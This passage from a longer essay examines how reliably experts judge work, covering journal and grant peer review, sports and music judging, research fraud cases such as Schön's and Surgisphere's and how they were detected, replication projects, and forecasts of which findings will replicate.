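The sociologist Kyle Siler and two colleagues followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The three journals published 62 of them, and 757 others eventually appeared elsewhere. Manuscripts with more favourable reviews generally received more citations. But at least one of the three journals had rejected each of the 14 most cited papers, and editors had turned away 12 of the top 15 without sending them to reviewers.

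These journals reject nearly everything, so this failure is less serious than it looks. At least one of them had turned away 77% of all manuscripts without review, almost the same as the 80% (12 of 15) of the most cited papers that were rejected at that stage. The editors' first screening therefore shows no sign that they were either biased against outstanding papers or able to recognise them. Some of the rejections were also reasonable because an excellent biotechnology paper, for example, may not suit a journal for practising doctors.

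Editors at some leading journals quickly reject most papers before peer review. At *Science*, they reject about 80% of submissions this way, according to the University of Vermont. On average, journals' rejections are informative. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts later received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

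Citation counts are a poor measure of a paper's quality. A paper can be cited because it offers a convenient method, because many people work on its topic, or because other researchers want to refute it. Many of the most cited papers in science describe widely used methods, while a correct and original result in a small field may attract few citations. Reviewers' decisions can also affect the count, because publication in a famous journal brings a paper more readers. Even if reviewers chose papers at random, those papers might be cited more as a result, making the reviewers seem to have chosen well.

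### Choosing between good research proposals

Panels that award research grants have to rank work that nobody has done yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks groups of scientists to score each application. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about which applications were better, and the result seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

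Hamilton (2018) explains in a university news report, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent, giving worse scores when they found more weaknesses. But different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

All the applications in this experiment were good enough that the NIH had funded them, some at the first attempt and the others after revision. Agreement, like correlation, is naturally lower when the range of quality is this narrow. In data from two funding agencies, measures of agreement (where 1 is perfect) exceeded 0.6 across all proposals but could fall to zero when statisticians kept only the best ones. So the experiment shows how little reviewers help once the weak proposals are gone, but it can't show that grant reviewing is arbitrary in general.

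Discussion made the reviewers look more reliable than they were. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so one panel's consensus did not predict another panel's decision on the same application.

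Greater expertise may not help much. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether 81% to 82% of the poorer applications deserved funding, but on only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones, and pairs with more expertise did no better. The gap comes partly from where the cut-off lay, since two reviewers can differ widely about a poor application and still both reject it. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and considered many possible influences on agreement, including reviewers' experience and expertise. Most of the effects they found were small.

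Disagreement among reviewers would matter less if their average score predicted which projects succeed. An analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants found that better scores consistently went with more publications and citations. But Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that the data included many weak applications that the NIH would no longer fund, and repeated the analysis with the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%.

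Within this group, scores explained less than 1% of the variation in citations. If we took one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have had the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reviewers had some success at the very top, where applications in the best 2% received significantly more citations than the rest. But 17% of the grants with the best possible score produced no citations.

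Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best 20% of applications and leave the choice among them to a lottery or to the agency's priorities. People choosing between research plans written by a capable AI may also have trouble picking the best one. If all the plans are competent, their favourite may be little better than a random choice, and trying several would be safer where resources allow.

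### How a scoring code changes the task

Gymnastics judges seem to do much better. They mark routines that most of them could not perform, although nearly all international judges are former gymnasts. In *Judging the Judges*, Mercier and Heiniger (2018) analysed marks from 21 international competitions for execution, which is how cleanly a gymnast performs a routine. The artistic gymnastics data alone include 78,696 marks for 11,940 performances.

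Gymnastics judges made smaller errors on better routines, probably because the sport's Code of Points specifies how much to deduct for each fault. A nearly perfect routine has few faults, so judges have fewer chances to miss one or disagree about how serious it is. The code also gives judges a common rule for turning weaknesses into a score, which the NIH reviewers lacked.

The true quality of a routine is unknown, so "error" here means the difference between a judge's mark and the panel's median mark. This measures agreement, so it would not detect a mistake shared by the whole panel. Mercier and Heiniger recommend checking marks against video after the competition, though they warn that the people who do this may be biased too. They also found that judges whom the gymnastics federation had specially selected and given extra power over the result were no more accurate than the others.

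Even accurate judges may put the best gymnasts in the wrong order, because the gymnasts' performances are so similar. Suppose two finalists deserve 9.6 and 9.7, and a judge's errors for each have a standard deviation of 0.1. The judge will then put the worse gymnast ahead about 24% of the time. Mercier and Heiniger tried several ways to rate judges by how well they ranked gymnasts. These methods either duplicated the ordinary measure of accuracy or gave good judges poor ratings for one unlucky mistake, so the federation stopped using rankings to monitor its judges.

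Heiniger and Mercier (2018) extended the analysis to eight sports in a companion paper, also called *Judging the Judges*. In seven of them, including diving, figure skating and ski jumping, judges agreed more closely as performances approached perfection. The exception was dressage, in which a rider guides a horse through set movements. Dressage judges agreed most about average performances and increasingly disagreed about better ones. Heiniger and Mercier say the simplest explanation is that dressage judges have different ideas of what makes a good performance.

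Reviewing research is more like judging dressage than judging gymnastics. In gymnastics, a perfect execution mark means that the judge found nothing to deduct, so the scoring code largely lets judges recognize excellence by looking for faults. A similar code could cover parts of research, such as whether a trial assigned its patients at random. It could not easily cover originality, because a paper without faults may still be unimportant, and nobody can list in advance what a new idea should contain.

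### Judging musicians by ear and by eye

A scoring code doesn't remove every irrelevant influence. Earlier research cited by Mercier and Heiniger found that gymnasts tend to get better marks if they perform last rather than first, or if the previous gymnast did well. Order also matters in music competitions, which usually have no detailed list of deductions. In 2003, the economists Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours published an analysis of the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium, which decides at random when each finalist plays. They found that the order and timing of the performances helped to predict the final ranking, so the jury can't have been ranking the pianists on merit alone.

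Ginsburgh and van Ours also found that a high ranking helped a pianist's later career, regardless of the pianist's true ability. Checking the jury's choices against later success would therefore make the jury seem more accurate than it was. The same problem can arise when citations are used to check a journal's decisions.

In 2013, the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay asked participants to pick the winners of prestigious music competitions from six-second clips of the top three finalists. Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez (2026) explain in *When eyes outvote ears* that guessing would succeed a third of the time. Participants beat that rate when they watched silent video, and they did better with silent video than with sound alone or video with sound. Yet both musicians and non-musicians say that sound should matter more.

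The test counted an answer as correct only if it matched the jury's decision, and the juries had both seen and heard the musicians. The participants may have used the same superficial impressions as the jury, or a player's movements may reveal something real about the performance. The test therefore doesn't establish that expert juries choose winners by their appearance. The players were also very similar and the clips very short, which made it hard to tell them apart by sound.

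Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, replicated Tsay's result with a large sample, but participants did no better than chance with different videos of comparable performances. When the differences in quality were clearer, people judged most accurately from sound alone, according to *Judgment of togetherness in performances by musical duos*. *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips* reports that another of Tsay's findings, from 2014, did not replicate. The original result is therefore repeatable with the original clips but is weak evidence about how people judge music in general. The later experiments fit the pattern in research reviewing, where judges also do better when the differences in quality are large.

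### When can we trust an expert's intuition?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long held opposing views of expert judgement. Kahneman was known for research on its errors, and Klein for studies of people such as firefighters who make good decisions quickly. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only under two conditions, however confident the expert is. The situation must contain regular patterns that predict the outcome, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

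A gymnastics judge meets these conditions fairly well. The same movements and faults recur at every competition, and the judge can soon compare a mark with the panel's marks or with a video. Comparing marks with the panel mainly trains a judge to agree with colleagues, so the video is more valuable if independent people review it. A chess player's feedback depends even less on other people's opinions, because every game has a result.

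A reviewer may wait years to learn whether a paper was important, and often never finds out. The committee's decision comes sooner, but it mostly shows what other reviewers thought. Earlier papers are also a limited guide to judging original research, because what made them important may not be what makes the next one important. Reviewers have more opportunity to learn to recognize a biased trial or an invalid proof, since those faults recur and somebody can often demonstrate them.

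## Why does fabricated research pass review?

Reviewers can learn to recognise a biased trial because honest authors describe what they did, mistakes included. An author who invents results can describe a perfectly run trial that never took place and report the results it would probably have produced. Such a paper may contain none of the errors that the *BMJ*'s editors planted, so even a reviewer who is excellent at finding them might have nothing to report.

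Reviewers usually see only a summary of the data. A paper about 200 patients may give each group's average age and weight and a few percentages, but not each patient's measurements. A reviewer can check whether the conclusion follows from the summary, but usually can't check whether the patients existed.

Most reviewers therefore assume that the authors are honest. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) quotes Donald Levy, then editor of the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, defending this assumption. He thought that evaluating a paper becomes nearly impossible once the referee allows for fraud, and that screening every paper for it would badly damage science. On this view, even output-focused evaluation depends on trusting the author, as in Carlsmith's example of Bob's alibi.

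### How Jan Hendrik Schön fooled physicists

Levy was responding to the case of Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Laboratories. Between 2000 and 2002, Schön published more than 20 papers on the electrical properties of unusual materials, many of them in *Science* and *Nature*. He reported making transistors from single molecules and turning plastics into superconductors, which carry current without resistance. By 2001 he was publishing a paper every eight days, according to Garisto's *September 2002* (2022).

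Schön's reviewers saw text and graphs, and some of them asked for more. David Kaiser, reviewing a book about the case by the journalist Eugenie Samuel Reich in American Scientist (2009), explained how these requests helped Schön. If a reviewer asked whether he had looked for another effect that a real superconductor should show, he could supply a result that agreed perfectly with theory. Answering such questions strengthens an honest author's evidence, but it only made Schön's forgery more convincing. The reviewers were putting optimisation pressure on the forgery by telling him what they would accept.

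Some reviewers did notice problems. But according to *Philip Ball asks if fraud is a result of communication breakdowns*, they mentioned these casually after a glowing recommendation, so editors did not realise how serious the problems were. The editors were also in a hurry. *Science* published Schön's papers more than 25% faster than its average, and at least once its editors broke their own written policy by accepting a paper after a single review.

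The reviewers could have asked to see the raw data or a working device. Bell Labs' investigators later found that Schön had deleted virtually all his raw data, reportedly because his computer lacked memory (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*). No working devices remained, he had done nearly all the experimental work alone, and no colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results. A reviewer who insisted on seeing the data or a device might therefore have stopped a paper without proving fraud. But physicists did not expect this of reviewers. According to the head of the American Institute of Physics, reviewers' main tasks were to ensure that the results were physically reasonable and that the paper gave enough detail for others to question them.

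Other physicists exposed Schön by comparing his published graphs. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes how researchers at Bell Labs noticed that a graph in *Nature* strongly resembled one in *Science*, and told Lydia Sohn of Princeton University. The papers described different materials, yet the curves matched down to the noise, the random wiggles that should differ with every measurement. Paul McEuen of Cornell University then found part of the same noise in a 2000 paper about a third material. Sohn and McEuen later found two more sets of matching curves, and suspicion spread to six papers. Schön said he had mixed up the figures.

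This check required much less expertise than judging whether a plastic can be a superconductor, but it required comparing papers from different journals, which a reviewer of one manuscript has little reason to do. The paper from 2000 had been in print for about two years before anyone noticed the match. Meanwhile, other laboratories tried and failed to reproduce Schön's results, and many of their researchers blamed themselves.

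Bell Labs appointed the committee in May 2002, and by September it had found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined. Unlike the reviewers, the committee had electronic drafts of some papers that still contained the numbers behind the graphs. In a graph of a plastic's resistance at several densities of electric charge, it found that one curve was another multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. Anyone with both lists of numbers could have discovered this in minutes by dividing one by the other. Even McEuen, who had found the copied curves, was shocked to learn that Schön had also made up data.

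A later fraud was exposed much faster. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study suggesting that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine increased the risk of death in Covid-19 patients. The study drew on a huge hospital database that a small American company, Surgisphere, claimed to have collected, and it helped to halt major clinical trials (Offord, 2020, *The Surgisphere Scandal*). Critics soon pointed out that it included more hospital deaths in Australia than the whole country had recorded. Two weeks after publication, three of the four authors retracted the paper because Surgisphere would not give independent reviewers the full dataset (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*).

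The reviewers of a second Surgisphere study, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had not seen the raw data either, according to Medical Brief's *Grave medical journal failures force peer review rethink*. Critics of the *Lancet* study had an urgent reason to examine it and public death counts to compare it with, both of which may be missing when a fabricated paper addresses an obscure question.

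### What patient records revealed

These cases suggest that reviewers miss fabrication partly because they can't see the data. The best test of this comes from John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), Carlisle examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he also obtained a spreadsheet with every measurement for each patient.

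Carlisle coloured the cells to reveal repeated values, sorted the rows in different ways, and looked for sequences of numbers that recurred too often to be chance. "False data" included copied rows, impossible values and incorrect calculations. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if it contained so much false data that a journal would probably have retracted it after publication.

| | Patient records available | No patient records |
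|---|---|---|
| Trials examined | 153 | 373 |
| Trials with false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Zombie trials | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

The two columns are not a fair comparison, because at first Carlisle asked for records only when a trial already seemed suspicious. But only 16 of the spreadsheets came from that period. The other 137 arrived after early 2019, when the journal began routinely requesting records for manuscripts from the seven countries that submitted the most. At least 51 of those 137 spreadsheets (37%) contained false data, even if all 16 of the earlier ones did too.

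Comparing trials from the same countries before and after the change removes more of the bias. In the five countries that submitted the most trials, Carlisle found false data in 12 of 179 trials (7%) before the change and 44 of 115 (38%) after it. If the true share stayed the same, the journal had previously been catching fewer than one in five of the trials with false data. Carlisle's statistical analysis also linked the increase to having the records and found no clear separate effect of the date.

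One person judged all the trials, so differences in skill between judges can't explain the result. Carlisle may have improved with practice or become more suspicious, but either change would have to be large enough to raise the rate more than fivefold. The strongest objection is that the verdicts are one person's opinion. Carlisle knew who had written each trial, and acknowledged being less inclined to trust authors who had submitted a zombie trial before. Some of the false data also came from honest mistakes, and the journal published two of the trials after working with their authors to correct what seemed to be minor, unintentional errors.

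Even with access to the data, fabrication was hard to detect. Carlisle edited one trial through five revisions before anyone requested its spreadsheet, which had 536 rows and 91 columns. Carlisle found the copied segments only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight, and the full analysis took more than 24 hours. With another trial, Carlisle had the spreadsheet but did not notice the repeated sequences until the paper's fourth revision. Its authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data. So a judge needs the data and the skill to examine it, and even then may need several attempts.

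Carlisle had earlier developed a check that works without patient records. In a randomised trial, the groups should differ at the start only by chance, so a statistician can calculate how large the differences should typically be. In 2012, Carlisle showed that the groups in one researcher's published trials were very unlikely to have resulted from proper randomisation. An investigation led to the retraction of 172 papers, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*.

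The method works best when one author has published many suspicious trials. It is much weaker on a single paper. At the threshold another leading journal used, it would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data at *Anaesthesia*. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* points out that the method also can't reveal an author's intentions, since only an investigation can distinguish fraud from an honest error.

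*Anaesthesia* has since asked for data more widely. For nine months in 2023 and 2024, it requested patient records and statistical code for every trial it sent to reviewers (Bramley, 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*).

### Copied images that reviewers could see

Reviewers sometimes miss fabrication even when they have all the evidence they need to detect it. Biologists often publish photographs called Western blots, in which dark bands show whether a sample contains a particular protein. An author who lacks a result can reuse a blot from another experiment, perhaps after rotating it or copying a single band.

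*The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) examined 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. Elisabeth Bik checked the images by eye, adjusting the colours with ordinary software when something seemed odd. Casadevall and Fang then checked each suspicious paper, and all three had to agree. They found inappropriately duplicated images in 782 papers, or 3.8%.

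In 230 of these 782 papers, the same image appeared twice, which could easily be an accident. In 356, the authors had shifted, rotated or reversed an image, and in 196 they had altered part of one. Bik and colleagues could not establish intent, but they considered at least half of the papers suggestive of deliberate manipulation. Other papers by the same authors had a higher rate of problems, 11.1%.

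All three authors agreed on 90.4% of the papers that Bik had picked out, so the duplications were usually clear to someone who knew where to look. Reviewers probably missed them because they were concentrating on the biology and had no reason to compare one band with another. At the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspected the images in all manuscripts before publication, only 0.3% of papers contained duplications, compared with 12.4% at the worst journal. Inspection probably explains some of that gap, but authors may also have taken more care, or sent dubious images to a journal that checked less closely.

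Paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers and sell them to researchers, have made image checks more important but less reliable. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, which describes a publisher's adoption of screening software, reports that paper mills use old images, falsified images and now figures made by AI. Software can compare a manuscript's images with a large library of published ones, which no reviewer could do from memory, but an AI-generated image may have no original to match.

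### A fake paper sent to 304 journals

For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in Science in 2013, the journalist John Bohannon submitted versions of a fake cancer study to 304 open-access journals, all of which were free to read and charged authors to publish. The supposed authors and their universities did not exist, and the study had obvious flaws. For instance, the treated cells received the drug dissolved in alcohol, but the untreated cells used for comparison received no alcohol, so alcohol alone could explain why the treated cells grew more slowly.

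By the time the article went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The others had apparently closed or were still considering it. About 60% of the decisions showed no sign of peer review. Only 36 submissions received comments about any of the paper's scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

The test had no comparison group of journals that charge readers instead of authors. *The Science Peer Review Sting* argued that Bohannon needed one to show that the problem was specific to open access, but predicted that open-access journals would still have accepted the paper more often. Bohannon had also deliberately included many poor journals. The counts in Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) show that 137 of the 304 publishers were on a list of suspected "predatory" ones, which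 take fees but provide little or no real review. Of the publishers on that list that reached a decision, 82% accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in a respected directory.

So the results are poor evidence of whether a competent reviewer can detect fraud, especially as Bohannon had made the flaws easy to see. They are better evidence of how incentives affect the judge. A publisher that earns money only from accepted papers has reason to ignore its reviewers, as editors appear to have done in those 16 cases. *PLOS ONE* also charged authors, but it asked about the study's ethics, sent the paper to reviewers and rejected it.

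### How much fraud does nobody find?

A hopeful reader could take these cases as evidence that judging work is easier than doing it. Sohn and McEuen exposed years of supposed discoveries using only published graphs. Bik could examine thousands of papers by eye, and Carlisle usually needed hours to check a trial that should have taken months to run. Once someone has found a copied curve or a duplicated image, others can confirm it quickly.

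But the effort of checking a fraudulent study should be compared with the effort of forging it, because the forger didn't do the work of an honest study either. Inventing a trial takes much less work than running one, and copying blocks of rows in a spreadsheet probably takes far less than the 24 hours Carlisle spent finding them. If checking takes longer than forging, a few careful judges can't keep up with many forgers, even if they would eventually catch each one.

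The known cases are also a biased sample. Schön reused the same noise, and many of the researchers whom Carlisle and Bik caught had copied numbers or pictures. Someone who generates new random noise for every graph leaves no copies to find. We expect the exposed forgeries to be cruder than the rest, so we can infer little from them about how easy the others are to catch. Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, said after the Schön case that the journals seldom received hints of fabricated data, "although we don't know what's not being caught".

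Retractions give a very low estimate of how much research is fabricated. Bik and colleagues reported that by May 2016, journals had retracted about 0.017% of the articles in PubMed, a large database of medical and biological research. Around 2% of the papers in their sample contained images suggesting deliberate manipulation, more than a hundred times the retraction rate. The sample covered only certain kinds of biology, but they looked for only one kind of problem and would have missed others. In surveys they cite, 1.9% of researchers admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data, and others presumably did so without admitting it.

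More recent estimates are higher but vary widely. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports problems in 40% of the papers on one type of brain haemorrhage, and cites rates from 4% to more than 25% in other samples. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* covers trials that doctors rely on. Researchers screened 374 trials from 18 published reviews of evidence on pregnancy and childbirth, and concluded that 95 were not trustworthy enough to include. Removing them made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six reviews. None of these figures can serve as a rate for science as a whole, because the fields were chosen for examination, perhaps because they looked suspicious, and an untrustworthy trial isn't always fraudulent.

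Detected forgeries can't provide a catch rate, because nobody knows how many others escaped. Carlisle sometimes found false data only on a second or third look at a spreadsheet, and Bik and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell how many duplicated images they had missed. Experimenters could mix forged spreadsheets with real ones and count how many forgeries a judge catches, as the *BMJ* did with planted errors. But that would measure the catch rate only for forgeries the experimenters could devise, and a more skilled forger might do better.

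## What does repeating a study reveal that reading it does not?

A paper can be free of fraud and mistakes and still be wrong. Suppose an experiment tests whether a pleasant smell makes people more generous, with 20 people in a scented room and 20 in an ordinary one. If the more generous people happen to be in the scented room, the smell will seem to work. The researchers can accurately describe everything they did, and a reviewer will find nothing to correct.

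To guard against such luck, researchers calculate a *p*-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as theirs if the treatment has no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 5%. So about one in twenty studies of a useless treatment will produce a significant result, which is called a false positive.

### How honest research produces false results

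False positives can make up much of what journals publish, even if only one in twenty tests of a false hypothesis gives a significant result. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, only 100 of which are true, and use samples so small that each study has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect. They will get 50 significant results from the true hypotheses and 45 from the false ones (5% of 900). False positives would make up 4.5% of the papers if journals published all 1,000 results, but 47% if they published only the 95 significant ones.

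Studies with larger samples detect more of the true effects, so a smaller share of the published results is false. If each study had a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a third of the published results (45 of 135) would be false. But someone reading one of these papers can't see the hundreds of results that nobody published.

The assumption that only one hypothesis in ten is true may be realistic for journals that favor surprising results. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) used psychologists' forecasts to estimate how likely each of 44 hypotheses from three leading psychology journals was to be true before anyone tested it. The median estimate was 9%. They also estimated that about 43% of the significant findings in those journals were false positives.

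Selection also happens within a single study. A researcher may measure ten outcomes, or try several rules for excluding participants, and report the combination that gave a positive result. According to the blog Replication Index, a 2011 analysis found that common practices like these can raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to more than 50%. Many researchers do this without meaning to mislead, because each choice seems reasonable once they have seen the data. The paper then describes only one analysis, so a reviewer can't tell how many others were tried.

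Published studies tend to overstate even real effects. A small study of a weak effect reaches statistical significance only if chance makes the effect look larger than it is, so a journal that publishes only significant results will mostly publish exaggerated ones.

### What happened when researchers repeated published studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports the results of repeating 100 studies that three psychology journals published in 2008. The 270 contributors asked the original researchers for their materials and for comments on each replication plan, and registered the plans publicly. Of the original studies, 97% reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.40 in the original studies and 0.20 in the replications.

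The economist Colin Camerer and colleagues led two similar projects, described in *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021). The first, in 2016, repeated 18 experiments from two top economics journals. The second, in 2018, repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. To allow for exaggerated effects in the original studies, the researchers in the second project began each replication with enough participants to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters of the original size. If they found nothing, they added participants until they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size.

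The cancer biology project shows how much a paper can leave out. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report that they planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but managed only 50, from 23 papers. The data needed to calculate effect sizes was public for only four of the 193 experiments. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for experiments that had originally found an effect, the median effect was 85% smaller when they were repeated. Of these original effects, 40% passed at least three of five statistical tests of replication, compared with 80% of original findings of no effect.

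The newest and broadest results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but some fields had so few papers that these differences could easily be due to chance.

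| Project | What the researchers repeated | Main test of success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 100 studies | Significant result in the same direction | 36% |
| Economics (2016) | 18 experiments | Significant result in the same direction | 61% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 social science experiments | Significant result in the same direction | 62% |
| Cancer biology (2021) | 50 experiments | At least three of five statistical tests | 46% of the 112 effects tested this way |
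| SCORE (2026) | 164 social and behavioural science papers | Significant result in the same direction | 49% |

The replication success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions to the same replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the new data with the original data, which makes success more likely because every original result was positive. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect lies within the range of values the replication makes plausible. That test also counts a replication as a failure if it finds a much larger effect than the original.

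SCORE researchers also reanalysed the original data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that only 24% of 600 papers had available data. Researchers repeated the published analysis for 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result for 74%. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts per paper each chose their own method. These analysts reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of their analyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original.

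AI models can now do some of this work. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a system that reanalysed the data from 180 studies. It produced no usable estimate for 11 and reached the original conclusion for 80% of the rest. In a smaller set that people had also reanalysed, the system reached the original conclusion 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the people. But no reanalysis can correct for an unlucky sample. If the generous people happened to be in the scented room, every competent analyst will find that the smell worked.

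### Does a failed replication refute the original?

A single failed replication doesn't show that the original finding was wrong. The replication may have failed by chance, or because the researchers made a mistake or changed something that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama to provoke a political reaction. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on why the effect occurs.

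A failed replication also doesn't settle whether the wider theory is true. In one well-known study, people became less religious after looking at a picture of Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker*, supposedly because it made them think analytically. The study did not replicate, but two psychologists point out in Social Science Space's *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020) that analytical thinking may still be related to religious belief. A successful replication doesn't settle the theory either, because it may repeat a flaw in the original design.

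These are good reasons not to dismiss a finding after one failure, but bad luck can't explain why half of the replications failed. If the effects had been as large as the original SCORE papers reported, a typical replication would have had a 99.6% chance of detecting them. Careless replication is also an unlikely explanation. In the psychology project, the strength of the original evidence predicted success better than the experience and expertise of the researchers who repeated the study. Many of the missing effects therefore probably don't exist, are much smaller than reported, or depend on conditions that the original researchers did not identify. Any of these would be a problem for someone who wants to rely on the finding.

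The opposite error, abandoning an effect that is real, is harder to detect. Kane and Kimmelman (2021) note in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* that nobody knows how often cancer researchers make it. Replication projects mostly select positive findings, so they provide little evidence about what a field has wrongly rejected.

### Can experts tell which findings will replicate?

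Several of these projects asked researchers to forecast the outcomes, which directly tests how much a reader can learn from a paper. Many of the forecasts came from prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay $1 if a study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents means the traders collectively give the study about a 70% chance of replicating.

Dreber and colleagues gave psychologists $100 each to bet on whether studies from the 2015 project would replicate. Market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 29 of the 41 studies with results (71%). In a survey before trading began, the participants' average forecast was correct 58% of the time, and giving more weight to people who considered themselves experts on a study lowered this to 50%. Predicting failure every time would have been correct 61% of the time, since 25 of the 41 studies failed to replicate.

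Gordon and colleagues pooled forecasts from prediction markets and surveys for 103 findings from four projects. About half of the findings replicated. The market forecasts were right 73% of the time and the survey forecasts 66%. Both were much more accurate when they predicted failure than when they predicted success. Of the 31 findings that traders expected to fail, only three replicated, but 25 of the 72 they expected to replicate failed. Some of those 25 may have failed because the replications were too small.

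Much of the forecasters' success may come from the original *p*-values. Findings with a *p*-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. These shares imply that predicting replication for every finding in the first group and none in the second would have been correct for 75 of the 103 findings, as many as the markets got right. This rule has the benefit of hindsight, but a later test used *p*-values in advance. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports on a market whose opening prices were based on the original *p*-values. The opening prices were correct for about 76% of 29 claims, and the final prices, after trading, for about 69%. The difference is only two claims, but it gives no sign that the traders' reading made the predictions more accurate.

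Forecasters also do badly when they have no earlier result to read. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found little evidence that researchers could forecast the results of 22 new tests of social science hypotheses. The hypotheses and statistical methods were also unusual, so the lack of earlier *p*-values may not be the only reason.

More recent forecasts of replications have done no better than the pooled ones. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, people assessed 3,000 papers for SCORE. When researchers checked the forecasts against 37 replications, a prediction market was typically right 73% of the time and groups that discussed each paper 68%. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between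 market prices and outcomes for classic psychology studies, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data. Traders expected 70% of the studies to replicate, but 57% did.

### Do non-experts do worse?

Expertise seems to matter surprisingly little in predicting whether a study will replicate. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020) reports an experiment in which 233 people without a doctorate in psychology read short descriptions of 27 studies, 14 of which had replicated. Those who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw how strong the original evidence was, both as a number and in words such as "moderate evidence", were right 67% of the time.

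When the laypeople agreed about whether a study would replicate, they were usually right. According to the researchers' summary on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, participants largely agreed about 14 of the studies and were right about 13 of them. They were divided over the remaining 13 studies, of which five replicated.

Experts probably still had an advantage. In the two projects that supplied these 27 studies, the researchers' average survey forecasts were right for 34 of 45 findings, or 76%. But averaging many people's forecasts usually makes them more accurate, and the laypeople's 59% and 67% are for individual answers.

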